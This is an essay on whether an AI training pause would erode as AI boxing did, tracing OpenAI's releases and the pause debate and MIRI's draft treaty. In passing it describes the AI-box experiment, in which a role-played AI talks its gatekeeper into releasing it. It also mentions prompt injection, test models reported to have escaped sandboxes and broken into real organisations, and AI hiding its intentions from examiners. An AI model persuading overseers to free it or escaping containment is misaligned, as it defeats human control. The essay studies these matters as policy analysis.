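# Would an AI pause erode as AI isolation did? The argument and the replies of pause advocates

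## How AI isolation ended, and what a pause would restrict

An AI pause is a halt to training AI systems more capable than those that already exist, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Its advocates mostly doubt that anyone can yet control much more capable systems. AI isolation (also called containment or boxing) is an older proposal to build powerful systems but keep them away from the internet, tools and most people. Many early writers on AI risk assumed that developers would routinely do something like this, but developers connected their models to the web, then to other companies' software, then to users' own accounts, because connected models were worth more. Critics of a pause expect the same commercial and competitive pressure to erode it. Advocates reply that a treaty limiting computing power differs in kind from a company's choice about its own product.

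The comparison between a pause and AI isolation depends on getting the history right, and it is easy to confuse what outsiders expected of developers with what developers had committed to.

### Sealed hardware and a gatekeeper

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, had an imaginary questioner suggest keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the people would fail before the hardware did, because a mind much better than a human one would talk somebody into letting it out, even through a text-only terminal.

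Yudkowsky staged what he called the AI-box experiment to show that an AI could talk a person into releasing it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, the AI player could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, as long as he kept talking. Yudkowsky ran the experiment in March and again in July, agreeing to pay the gatekeeper $10 the first time and $20 the second if he failed. Both gatekeepers let him out. He has kept the conversations secret and called the results anecdotal, which seems right, since two games against volunteers are weak evidence of what a trained guard would do.

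Ten years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the idea further in a paper on "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. They concluded that every design should include physical isolation, but that isolation alone would never be enough. They still thought an oracle was safer than an AI that acts freely in the world, because it is easier to contain a system and get accurate answers from it than to make a free agent safe. Several other methods of control also work better on an isolated system.

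The objection to isolation that has aged best is that an AI can't be useful without also having influence, even if it never uses clever persuasion. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares set it out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. An AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete, they write, is safe and useless. If it can pass inventions to one trusted person, Alice, she will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand to get anything remarkable out of it, and at that point she is its arms and legs. On this view, a developer who wants the AI to be useful will keep widening its channel of influence. Yudkowsky and Soares took part in the debate they describe, but their prediction is easy to check against what developers did.

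### From GPT-2 to agents, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took most of the dated steps below and published its reasons for each one. Other developers' histories differ in detail.

The first step concerned who could have a copy of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but declined to release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people would misuse it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It did not adopt a "staged release" of successively larger versions until May, MIT Technology Review reported. By August, when OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters,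 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

OpenAI released the full model in November. It said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that the release would help people detect the model's output, and that other developers would benefit from seeing a staged release completed. Readers in a survey had also found the full model's text barely more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). OpenAI earned no money from any of this, and any gains were in reputation and experience.

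In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a commercial product through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back without the customers ever holding the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring this to open release. Revenue would pay for research, small firms could use a model too expensive for them to run, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI started with a private beta and reviewed each application before it went live. That September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, crediting progress on safeguards such as a free content filter. The API carried only text, so it was about as narrow a channel as the one in Yudkowsky's experiment,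 but it connected GPT-3 to tens of thousands of developers whom OpenAI hardly knew.

GPT-3 had no information about events after its training data ended. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described a version that used text commands to search Microsoft's Bing, follow links and quote passages. They wanted its answers to be accurate, and required it to cite web pages so that human graders could check them. Graders preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time.

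The WebGPT team also thought about what could go wrong. If a model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to manufacture a reliable-looking source, and training would then reward it for doing so. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, and the team judged the risk very low. But they added, with a reference to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should grow with its capabilities, even during training. (WebGPT already had live access while it trained. Yudkowsky and Soares write that labs do not give models internet access at that stage, which is too generous.)

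Fifteen months later, on 23 March 2023, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to other companies' software through "plugins". The first came from Expedia, Instacart, Slack, Zapier and others, and OpenAI added a web browser and a tool for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that users had wanted this since ChatGPT launched. It also cited the company's own research, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. The Decoder noted that the browser put OpenAI in open competition with search engines. Testers had warned that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore limited the browser to fetching pages, not submitting forms, and ran the code in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) with no internet access. The company admitted that this made the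 sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

Both limits loosened in 2025. In January OpenAI launched Operator, an agent, or a system that carries out tasks by itself. It could click, type, fill in forms and order groceries in its own browser. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and was supposed to ask before placing an order. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) promised to save users time and bring businesses "higher rates of conversion", meaning that more of their visitors would buy. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI firms as racing to free AI from the chat box. By July Operator was part of ChatGPT.

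In June OpenAI gave Codex, its agent for writing software, internet access, which let it install the packages a program depends on and run tests that need outside resources (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI left the access off by default. *Codex agent internet access*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "complex tradeoffs." OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Agent internet access*, lists risks including leaked secrets and prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page's text hijack the agent.

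By the summer of 2026, even the sealed test environment was in question. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that models from at least three companies had reached the open internet during testing and broken into real organisations. Some security specialists responded that test sandboxes should have controlled internet access, arguing that tests under unrealistic conditions cannot measure what a model can do. One of them, Dan Lahav, runs a testing firm whose configuration errors had let models out. OpenAI, which had confirmed that its model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, said it would monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aim to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

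### Expectations and restrictions

OpenAI never had a policy of isolation, so none of these steps ended one. It served GPT-3 to outside customers from the first day. The belief that developers would isolate powerful systems was held by outsiders. Some were sceptics who, as Yudkowsky and Soares recall, thought nobody would be dumb enough to do otherwise. Others were researchers like Armstrong, who recommended isolation as a precaution. The forecast about how companies would behave turned out to be wrong, but OpenAI broke no earlier promise when it put WebGPT online.

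OpenAI adopted four narrower restrictions and later dropped or loosened them. It withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months and kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for 17 months. Its rule that models could only read web pages when browsing lasted 22 months, until Operator, and its rule that they run code offline lasted 26 months, until Codex.

Not all of these cases look like erosion. Rival groups had already replicated GPT-2, so by November 2019 withholding it protected very little. OpenAI kept content filters and reviews of applications after it removed the GPT-3 waiting list. It had called the offline sandbox an initial choice and never promised to keep it. Operator and Codex were new products with new safeguards, so the older tools did not simply lose their limits. In all four cases, though, OpenAI set the limit for itself and decided alone when to lift it. In the last three, lifting the limit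 also gave it more customers or a more useful product. The cases are therefore decent evidence about voluntary limits, but less direct evidence about limits that somebody else enforces.

The WebGPT team's burden-of-proof principle fits neither description. It was a proposal by researchers. OpenAI could fairly say that it tested plugins before launching them, and nobody had specified how much proof would be enough.

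### Compute and frontier training

Most serious proposals for a pause are about compute, the computing power that goes into training or running an AI model. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP counts the total work. The speed of a chip is in FLOP per second.)

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run. For each token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so:

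6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

An Nvidia A100, a standard data-centre chip of the early 2020s, performs perhaps 125 trillion operations a second in practice. The job would take one such chip about 80 years, or a thousand of them about a month, which is 700,000 chip-hours. Work on this scale takes a building full of expensive hardware, which is why people who want to limit AI training focus on the chips.

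Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but is now far behind it. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. A legal cap set in FLOP therefore permits increasingly capable models unless somebody lowers it.

### The four variables of a pause

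People have used "pause" to describe very different proposals. In autumn 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, and found that they could not agree on what the word meant. Most versions differ in what the pause limits, whom it binds, how long it lasts and who enforces it.

The best-known pause proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent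 experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm and tracking of large pools of computing power. They said that AI development in general could continue.

A treaty-backed compute limit is a different proposal. The table uses the outline that participants in the 2023 debate more or less agreed on; treaty drafts are more detailed.

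| | March 2023 open letter | Treaty-backed compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training runs above a set amount of compute |
| Whom it binds | All AI labs | Developers in the participating countries; a ban on chip exports hampers the rest |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | As long as the parties choose, or until conditions hold |
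| Who enforces it | The labs themselves, with governments as a fallback | Governments, by monitoring high-performance chips |

Both versions restrict training and leave existing models alone, which is the main difference between a pause and isolation. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and OpenAI launched plugins the next day. A lab could have launched them while fully obeying the letter, since they only connected GPT-4, an existing model, to outside services. Isolation would have prohibited plugins but allowed the training of GPT-5. A company under a pause can therefore keep selling its current products but must give up the next generation, whereas isolating its models would immediately remove much of their value.

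"More powerful than GPT-4" is also hard to apply as a rule. A developer learns how powerful a model is only after training it, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. A cap on training compute, set in FLOP, lets a lab or an inspector calculate in advance whether a planned run is legal.

Few of the letter's supporters defended its proposed duration. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause, partly because most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Some participants preferred to wait until just before AI becomes dangerous and then pause for as long as the leader's head start lasts. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years. A single leading lab could in principle do this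 alone, without a treaty or law. Others wanted a pause until a regulator for frontier models exists, or an indefinite one. The Future of Life Institute itself has replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

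The open letter most resembles OpenAI's own restrictions of 2019 to 2025 in its enforcement. It relied first on the labs' consent, and they kept training. The signatories named no inspector or penalty and left governments to decide whether to step in. Under a treaty, a lab that wanted to resume training early would need its own government to change the law or stop enforcing it, and that government would be accountable to the other parties.

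## The critics' case that a pause would give way to the same pressure

Critics of a pause mostly argue about rival states, treaties and elections, and seldom mention AI isolation. No single critic sets out the whole comparison, so the version below joins together claims from several writers:

1. Isolation ended because connected systems earned more, and no firm could afford to hold back alone.
2. A pause asks firms and states to give up more than isolation did.
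3. A pause leaves those incentives in place.
4. Restrictions under that much pressure erode, so a pause will erode.

The claims about a pause come mainly from four essays. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) contributed to the debate whose participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) responds to a bill in the US Congress. Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026), published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is about distrust between governments.

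### What each premise needs

The explanation of why isolation ended comes mostly from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argued that an AI has to influence the world to be worth anything to its developer. They are not critics of a pause, and Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite, worldwide one. Their explanation is right only if developers connected their models to the outside world mainly for commercial gain, and a firm that refused stood to lose badly. OpenAI's published reasons from 2020 onwards support the first condition fairly well. The second is an inference from competition among firms, and OpenAI's record can't show what would have happened to a company that stayed offline.

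It is less obvious that a pause would require giving up more than isolation did, since a paused company would keep its current products. The premise holds only if the next generation of models would be worth more than internet access was for the last generation. Critics think it would be worth far more. Belrose says artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would be the most useful invention ever almost by definition, and expects autonomous weapons to be more powerful than nuclear ones. Barnett suggests that a country that broke an agreement and built advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. A pause would also require governments to give up a military advantage, whereas isolation involved only developers.

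The size of the sacrifice depends on what people expect the next systems to do. David Manheim, who argued for an international moratorium in the 2023 debate, wrote in the comments on Belrose's essay that AI is useful and profitable only if it is safe, and is otherwise Russian roulette. A government that agreed with him would give up very little by pausing. Belrose replied that advocates are unlikely to persuade every government that AI is so hard to control. The premise that a pause requires a large sacrifice therefore depends partly on a forecast of what governments will believe, and it would weaken if officials became more frightened.

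Barnett makes the most detailed case that the incentives would survive a pause, comparing AI development to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would collect more tax if no country undercut the others, and they have tried several times to stop the undercutting. Havens persist because any country that sets a low rate attracts capital. He argues that defecting from an AI pause would bring much larger rewards.

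Defecting would also get cheaper over time. Barnett cites a halving in the price of computation every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive (a 1,000% increase), hardware progress alone would cancel the increase within about a decade, after about three and a half halvings. He also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months. Together, the two trends would cancel the increase in about two years. That assumes a ban would slow neither kind of progress, which seems too pessimistic, though Barnett argues that better algorithms come mostly from small-scale work that would be hard to ban.

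The incentives remain only if the penalties for breaking a pause are too small or too unlikely to outweigh the gain. Advocates of a treaty dispute this premise more than any other. Amir thinks no penalty would solve the problem of trust, because each government would have to slow down today while fearing that its rival had not. By contrast, he expects armies to want, whatever their enemies do, a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, because a military whose systems escalate by themselves endangers itself first.

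A restriction may survive even strong pressure to abandon it. Another commenter on Belrose's essay offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful technology, useful in the short term and profitable or military, that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was an exact match. Industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive, and cloning people was never a large business, so frontier AI would be a harder case than either. But the CFC ban shows that profit and usefulness don't always defeat a ban, so the critics need to make a claim about how strong the pressure is, not just that it exists.

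The critics' argument also depends on the pause eroding soon enough to matter. A pause that collapsed after ten years might still have given its advocates most of what they wanted. Barnett thinks that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, which leaves open the possibility of a shorter pause without one.

### How a pause could give way

Some countries might refuse to join a pause. Belrose argues that each country stands to gain if it refuses to sign, or signs and continues in secret. A pause elsewhere adds to the temptation by giving countries that are behind a chance to get ahead. Leicht thinks one holdout would be enough to undermine a pause, since it would become a "compute haven" for everyone who wanted to keep going. He doubts the United States has enough influence over its allies, or leverage over China, to bring them all in. In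 countries where America is unpopular, a government might gain politically by staying out.

Work could then move to the holdouts. Belrose expects the least safety-conscious researchers to go first, and many could work remotely for a foreign lab instead of moving. Amir cites the American export controls on advanced chips as an example. Within a year of Washington tightening them, he writes, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, and capability had "migrated rather than disappeared". This is decent evidence that a determined country will look for a way around a rival's restrictions, but weaker evidence that China would evade a limit it had agreed to. Making a phone chip is also very different from carrying out a frontier training run.

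Developers might also carry on in secret. Belrose imagines illegal labs in the paused countries training models on rented computers abroad. A commenter on her essay predicted that every government would claim to comply, but that the United States would never audit its own secret labs and China would never check anything. Another commenter replied that nuclear inspectors have worked under an international agency since the Cold War, and that a country that expels them can expect harsh sanctions or worse.

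The critics disagree about how easily developers could hide frontier training, which depends on how much hardware it needs. Amir thinks data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy, and that nobody can inspect a model the way they would inspect a reactor. Leicht points out that today's AI depends on enormous data centres and an extremely complex supply chain, which a government could shut down if it accepted the consequences. But in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), a point-by-point reply to his essay, he predicted that motivated developers would then look for other methods, perhaps ones designed to escape notice. If Leicht is right about the present, a pause would be easiest to enforce at the start.

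A pause could also erode less visibly, through exceptions. Belrose expects labs operating legally to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by training a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that uses them more efficiently. A commenter on her essay considered a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP per training run. A developer could train a hundred specialised models just under the cap and connect them into one system, using about 10³⁰ FLOP in total. Someone else suggested allowing each developer only one run a year near the cap, with financial audits to catch anyone using shell companies.

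Governments could also lift a pause before its conditions are met. Belrose expects the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Pressure to resume would mount as countries outside the pause caught up, limiting how long it could last. She especially fears an abrupt end, because developers could then use years of chip improvements all at once (the compute overhang).

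The history of AI isolation is better evidence that a pause would be repealed than that developers would evade it by moving abroad or working in secret. OpenAI dropped its restrictions openly, one product at a time, and had no reason to hide the work or move it abroad. Critics who predict evasion have to rely on other precedents, and the nuclear one can be read two ways. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Manheim calls the same treaty mostly effective. Four new nuclear powers in half a century is a good result if the aim is to keep the number small, but Leicht believes a single defector can ruin a pause, and by that standard four is too many.

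The effects of a pause also depend on how tight the limit is. One commenter on Belrose's essay supposed, for illustration, that powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030 through a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. In that case, a cap of 10²³ would be easy to evade and would let other countries take the lead, while a cap of 10²⁸ would probably avoid both problems and still delay powerful AI. The commenter mostly agreed with Belrose about low caps, but saw this as a reason to set the cap high, not to reject a pause. This seems to me the best answer to her list of consequences, though the commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance where the dangerous level is.

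### Leicht's objection to pausing at home first

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, calls it "a reasonable pause". Moderate Democrats attacked the bill within hours. Leicht names Senators Warner and Fetterman, and quotes the phrases "idiocy" and "China First". *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* (2026) reports that the Washington Post's editorial board called the bill Sanders's "dumbest idea". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a pause infeasible, though he favours slowing down.

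Leicht agrees with most pause advocates, who want a treaty, that a pause by one country would fail. But he argues that they would end up with one anyway. Only a broad coalition could pass a domestic pause, and most of its members would care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies than about catastrophic risk. In a compromise, safety advocates would lose the provisions that mattered most to them, such as a ban on chip exports or limits on what companies develop internally. A treaty would also take far longer to negotiate than a bill would take to pass, so politicians with primaries approaching would settle for the bill and promise to deal with other countries later. Compute, money and talent would then move elsewhere, possibly outside the democracies.

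Leicht understands that advocates are proposing a mutual pause with China, but he doesn't expect it to survive Congress. This is a better argument than the one advocates often complain about. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an advocate keeps proposing a mutual pause while the opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the US national security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this requires officials with enough power to delay a popular bill while they negotiate, but without the power or interest to kill it. He also doubted that a movement able to persuade 60 senators would fail to persuade the president. His critic thought Leicht's own scenario was just as narrow, because it gives people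 worried about extinction enough power to make a pause popular but not enough to shape the pause.

The bill partly tests Leicht's prediction. Its sponsors did include a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. He thinks the ban would not stop supply chains from moving over time or other countries from pooling the chips they already have, and negotiators could still drop it. But the hostile reaction to the bill makes his scenario less likely, because if moderates won't vote for a pause, they won't pass the bad version either. It would probably take a serious AI accident to change their minds, and such an accident might also make other governments more willing to sign a treaty.

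Another reason Leicht opposes a pause is that he thinks the present situation is unusually lucky: progress depends on hardware that governments can track, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He thinks a pause might end all three conditions. His critic replied that a pause is meant to give people more time under the present conditions, not to change them. Leicht conceded that he had not developed the point well, but he doubted that the industry's finances, which depend on continued building, would survive a pause, so work might resume under worse conditions. He would rather start with transparency rules and independent audits, and add narrow interventions where those reveal problems. His critic asked what he would do if the audits showed that only a global pause was safe enough.

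### The fear that a pause would never end

Barnett worries about almost the opposite outcome. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass an indefinite ban, regulate so strictly that the effect is the same, or keep extending a pause meant to be short. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

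He thinks an AI pause would continue by default. If developers have to prove that a system is safe before they can resume, they may never manage it, because the main worry is that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. People who fear for their jobs might also want to keep the pause. And the longer the pause lasted, the more unused computing power would build up, which would make ending it look more dangerous.

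Barnett lists the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research among those that scientists or governments soon lifted, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became law, through a treaty in 1963. But the informal nuclear moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty, and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

An indefinite pause would also need an enforcer. If the cost of training keeps falling, Barnett argues, human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. Stopping everyone who could afford that would mean monitoring a great many people, and stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what researchers tell each other. He fears that the distrust and corruption this created would outlast the pause. He would think a global police state the lesser evil if an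 AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence for that was strong enough.

### Whether one critic can hold both fears

Belrose's objections that a pause would collapse and that it would last forever are alternatives, as she explained in the comments and later in a note at the top of her essay. She thinks governments very probably can't establish a global pause that works. If they did, she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

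That is not a contradiction. In the comments on her essay, she estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked, and a 1–2% chance of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI. She didn't estimate the chance that a pause would work. If it were 5%, the overall chance of tyranny from a pause would be about 1.5–2%, similar to her estimate of the risk a pause is meant to prevent. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous would weigh this differently, but a 30–40% chance of tyranny if a pause worked would give even someone fairly pessimistic about AI reason to hesitate.

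Manheim therefore challenged the 30–40% estimate. He asked what Belrose meant by the pause "working", since a new international body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty under which several countries inspect one another. He pointed out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had not produced a world dictatorship. Belrose replied that she had allowed for an ordinary treaty, but thought it very likely that a working pause would need global government. Neither showed how much enforcement a pause would need, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that.

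Manheim also objected to Belrose's account of how a pause would fail. He was not asking for an immediate pause, which he agreed nobody could monitor or enforce. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute, apply existing laws to AI and commit to building an international regime. Belrose answered that a delay changed nothing, because advocates would still end up either pausing with too few countries or backing down. Manheim thought that treaties that fall short of their aims can still be worth having. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war, failed to prevent it but in his view changed a great deal. He couldn't think of many treaties that had backfired, though he conceded that a weak treaty might get in the way of a stronger one.

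Belrose's two objections cover every case only if no pause could last without being oppressive. Barnett's argument allows for such a pause, since he expects a police state to become necessary only after a few decades. The two critics' forecasts are also in some tension, because Belrose expects political pressure to end a pause early, while Barnett expects it to keep one going. Both could be right about different places. One country might turn a short pause into a permanent ban, as Germany did with nuclear power, while developers elsewhere carried on. The pause would then fail because it did not cover the world, which is a different failure from the one that ended OpenAI's restrictions.

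## The advocates' reply: a treaty on compute is not a product choice

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics about why developers never isolated AI. They answer the question in the title of *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* with "They won't." An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web makes more money than one that can't. They think that if one company isolated its AI anyway, an AI built by a more reckless company would end up controlling the future.

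Critics treat this history as a sign that a pause would fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that only a rule that binds everyone could work, since any company would lose too much by holding back alone. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies the same reasoning to countries. In a passage that *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes, they say they want enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none would lose by halting, rather than one country stopping and falling behind.

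Advocates give four reasons why a compute treaty would last longer than isolation did. It would stop rivals at the same time, outsiders would enforce it, and it would restrict scarce hardware. Isolation was also never a rule, so its history is poor evidence about how long rules last. The strength of these reasons depends on the treaty's terms.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. People could go on using existing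 models.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could do nothing without the consent of both. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, review training runs and keep a list of permitted training methods, and either country could veto its decisions. Any other state could join the agreement, and the council could add members of its own. Countries in the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it, which would give outsiders a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

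The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Under the proposed treaty, GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval. GPT-4 used perhaps twenty times the treaty's maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that maximum. The limit is much closer to the 10²³ cap that a commenter on Belrose's essay thought would be easy to evade than to the 10²⁸ cap the commenter preferred. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and to leave a margin for better methods.

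Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

The most unusual articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cap on compute alone would soon fail. Their draft therefore restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on improved AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would have to penalise its own researchers who break the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the restricted work.

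If one government suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

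The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), but they leave the exact conditions open.

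They concede that there isn't yet the political will for this, so they also sketch a hypothetical gradual start. The American and Chinese leaders would begin by declaring that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them. The treaty would come only in the fourth of six stages. The last two cover making superintelligence safe and then building it.

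### Rivals would stop together

A company that kept its model offline would have lost customers to competitors that didn't, but a treaty would require those competitors to stop too. Scher and colleagues describe the current race as a collective action problem, in which even people who fear the outcome keep going because stopping alone achieves little. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might gain a couple of years.

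But a treaty also makes secret cheating more rewarding, because the cheater would have no competitors. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if both governments wanted to cheat, they might deliberately negotiate weak monitoring, so that an apparent agreement to pause would really be an agreement to defect. Another thought that even this would be a big win, because companies would lose the prospect of enormous profits, and secret projects couldn't improve their systems by testing them on the public. Others replied that safety researchers would then be studying old public models while governments built quite different ones in secret. One supposed that private labs would take one year to build superintelligence and a secret government programme would take ten, but still preferred the labs because they gave the government no chance of building it safely. The extra nine years would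 be valuable to anyone less certain of that, but only if safety researchers could do something useful without access to the secret systems.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argued that anyone who cheated on a treaty would gain nothing. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. Only governments that believe this would lose the temptation to cheat.

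Another worry is that China, which is behind in chipmaking, would use a pause to catch up. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that America couldn't pause unless chipmaking research and the construction of chip factories stopped too. MIRI's draft would do most of this. It restricts research on AI chips and how to make them, requires both countries to consent before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment, and lets the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. But China could block the production limit, so the United States would have to secure that limit before signing.

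### Somebody else would enforce the limit

OpenAI could drop its own restrictions whenever it liked. Under MIRI's draft, a lab that wanted to train above the cap would have to persuade both the US and Chinese governments to raise it. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It is probably the clearest difference between the draft and OpenAI's self-imposed restrictions.

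But the double veto can also block a lower cap. If researchers found better methods in spite of the restrictions, the cap would need to come down. The director-general could lower it at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either country could let the old cap return by refusing its consent. The treaty would then permit increasingly capable models, even though no one had voted to weaken it.

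It would also let the technical body authorise training above the cap for medicine, self-driving vehicles and anything else the director-general considered safe, as long as neither country objected. Developers would then have a strong incentive to describe valuable products as medical.

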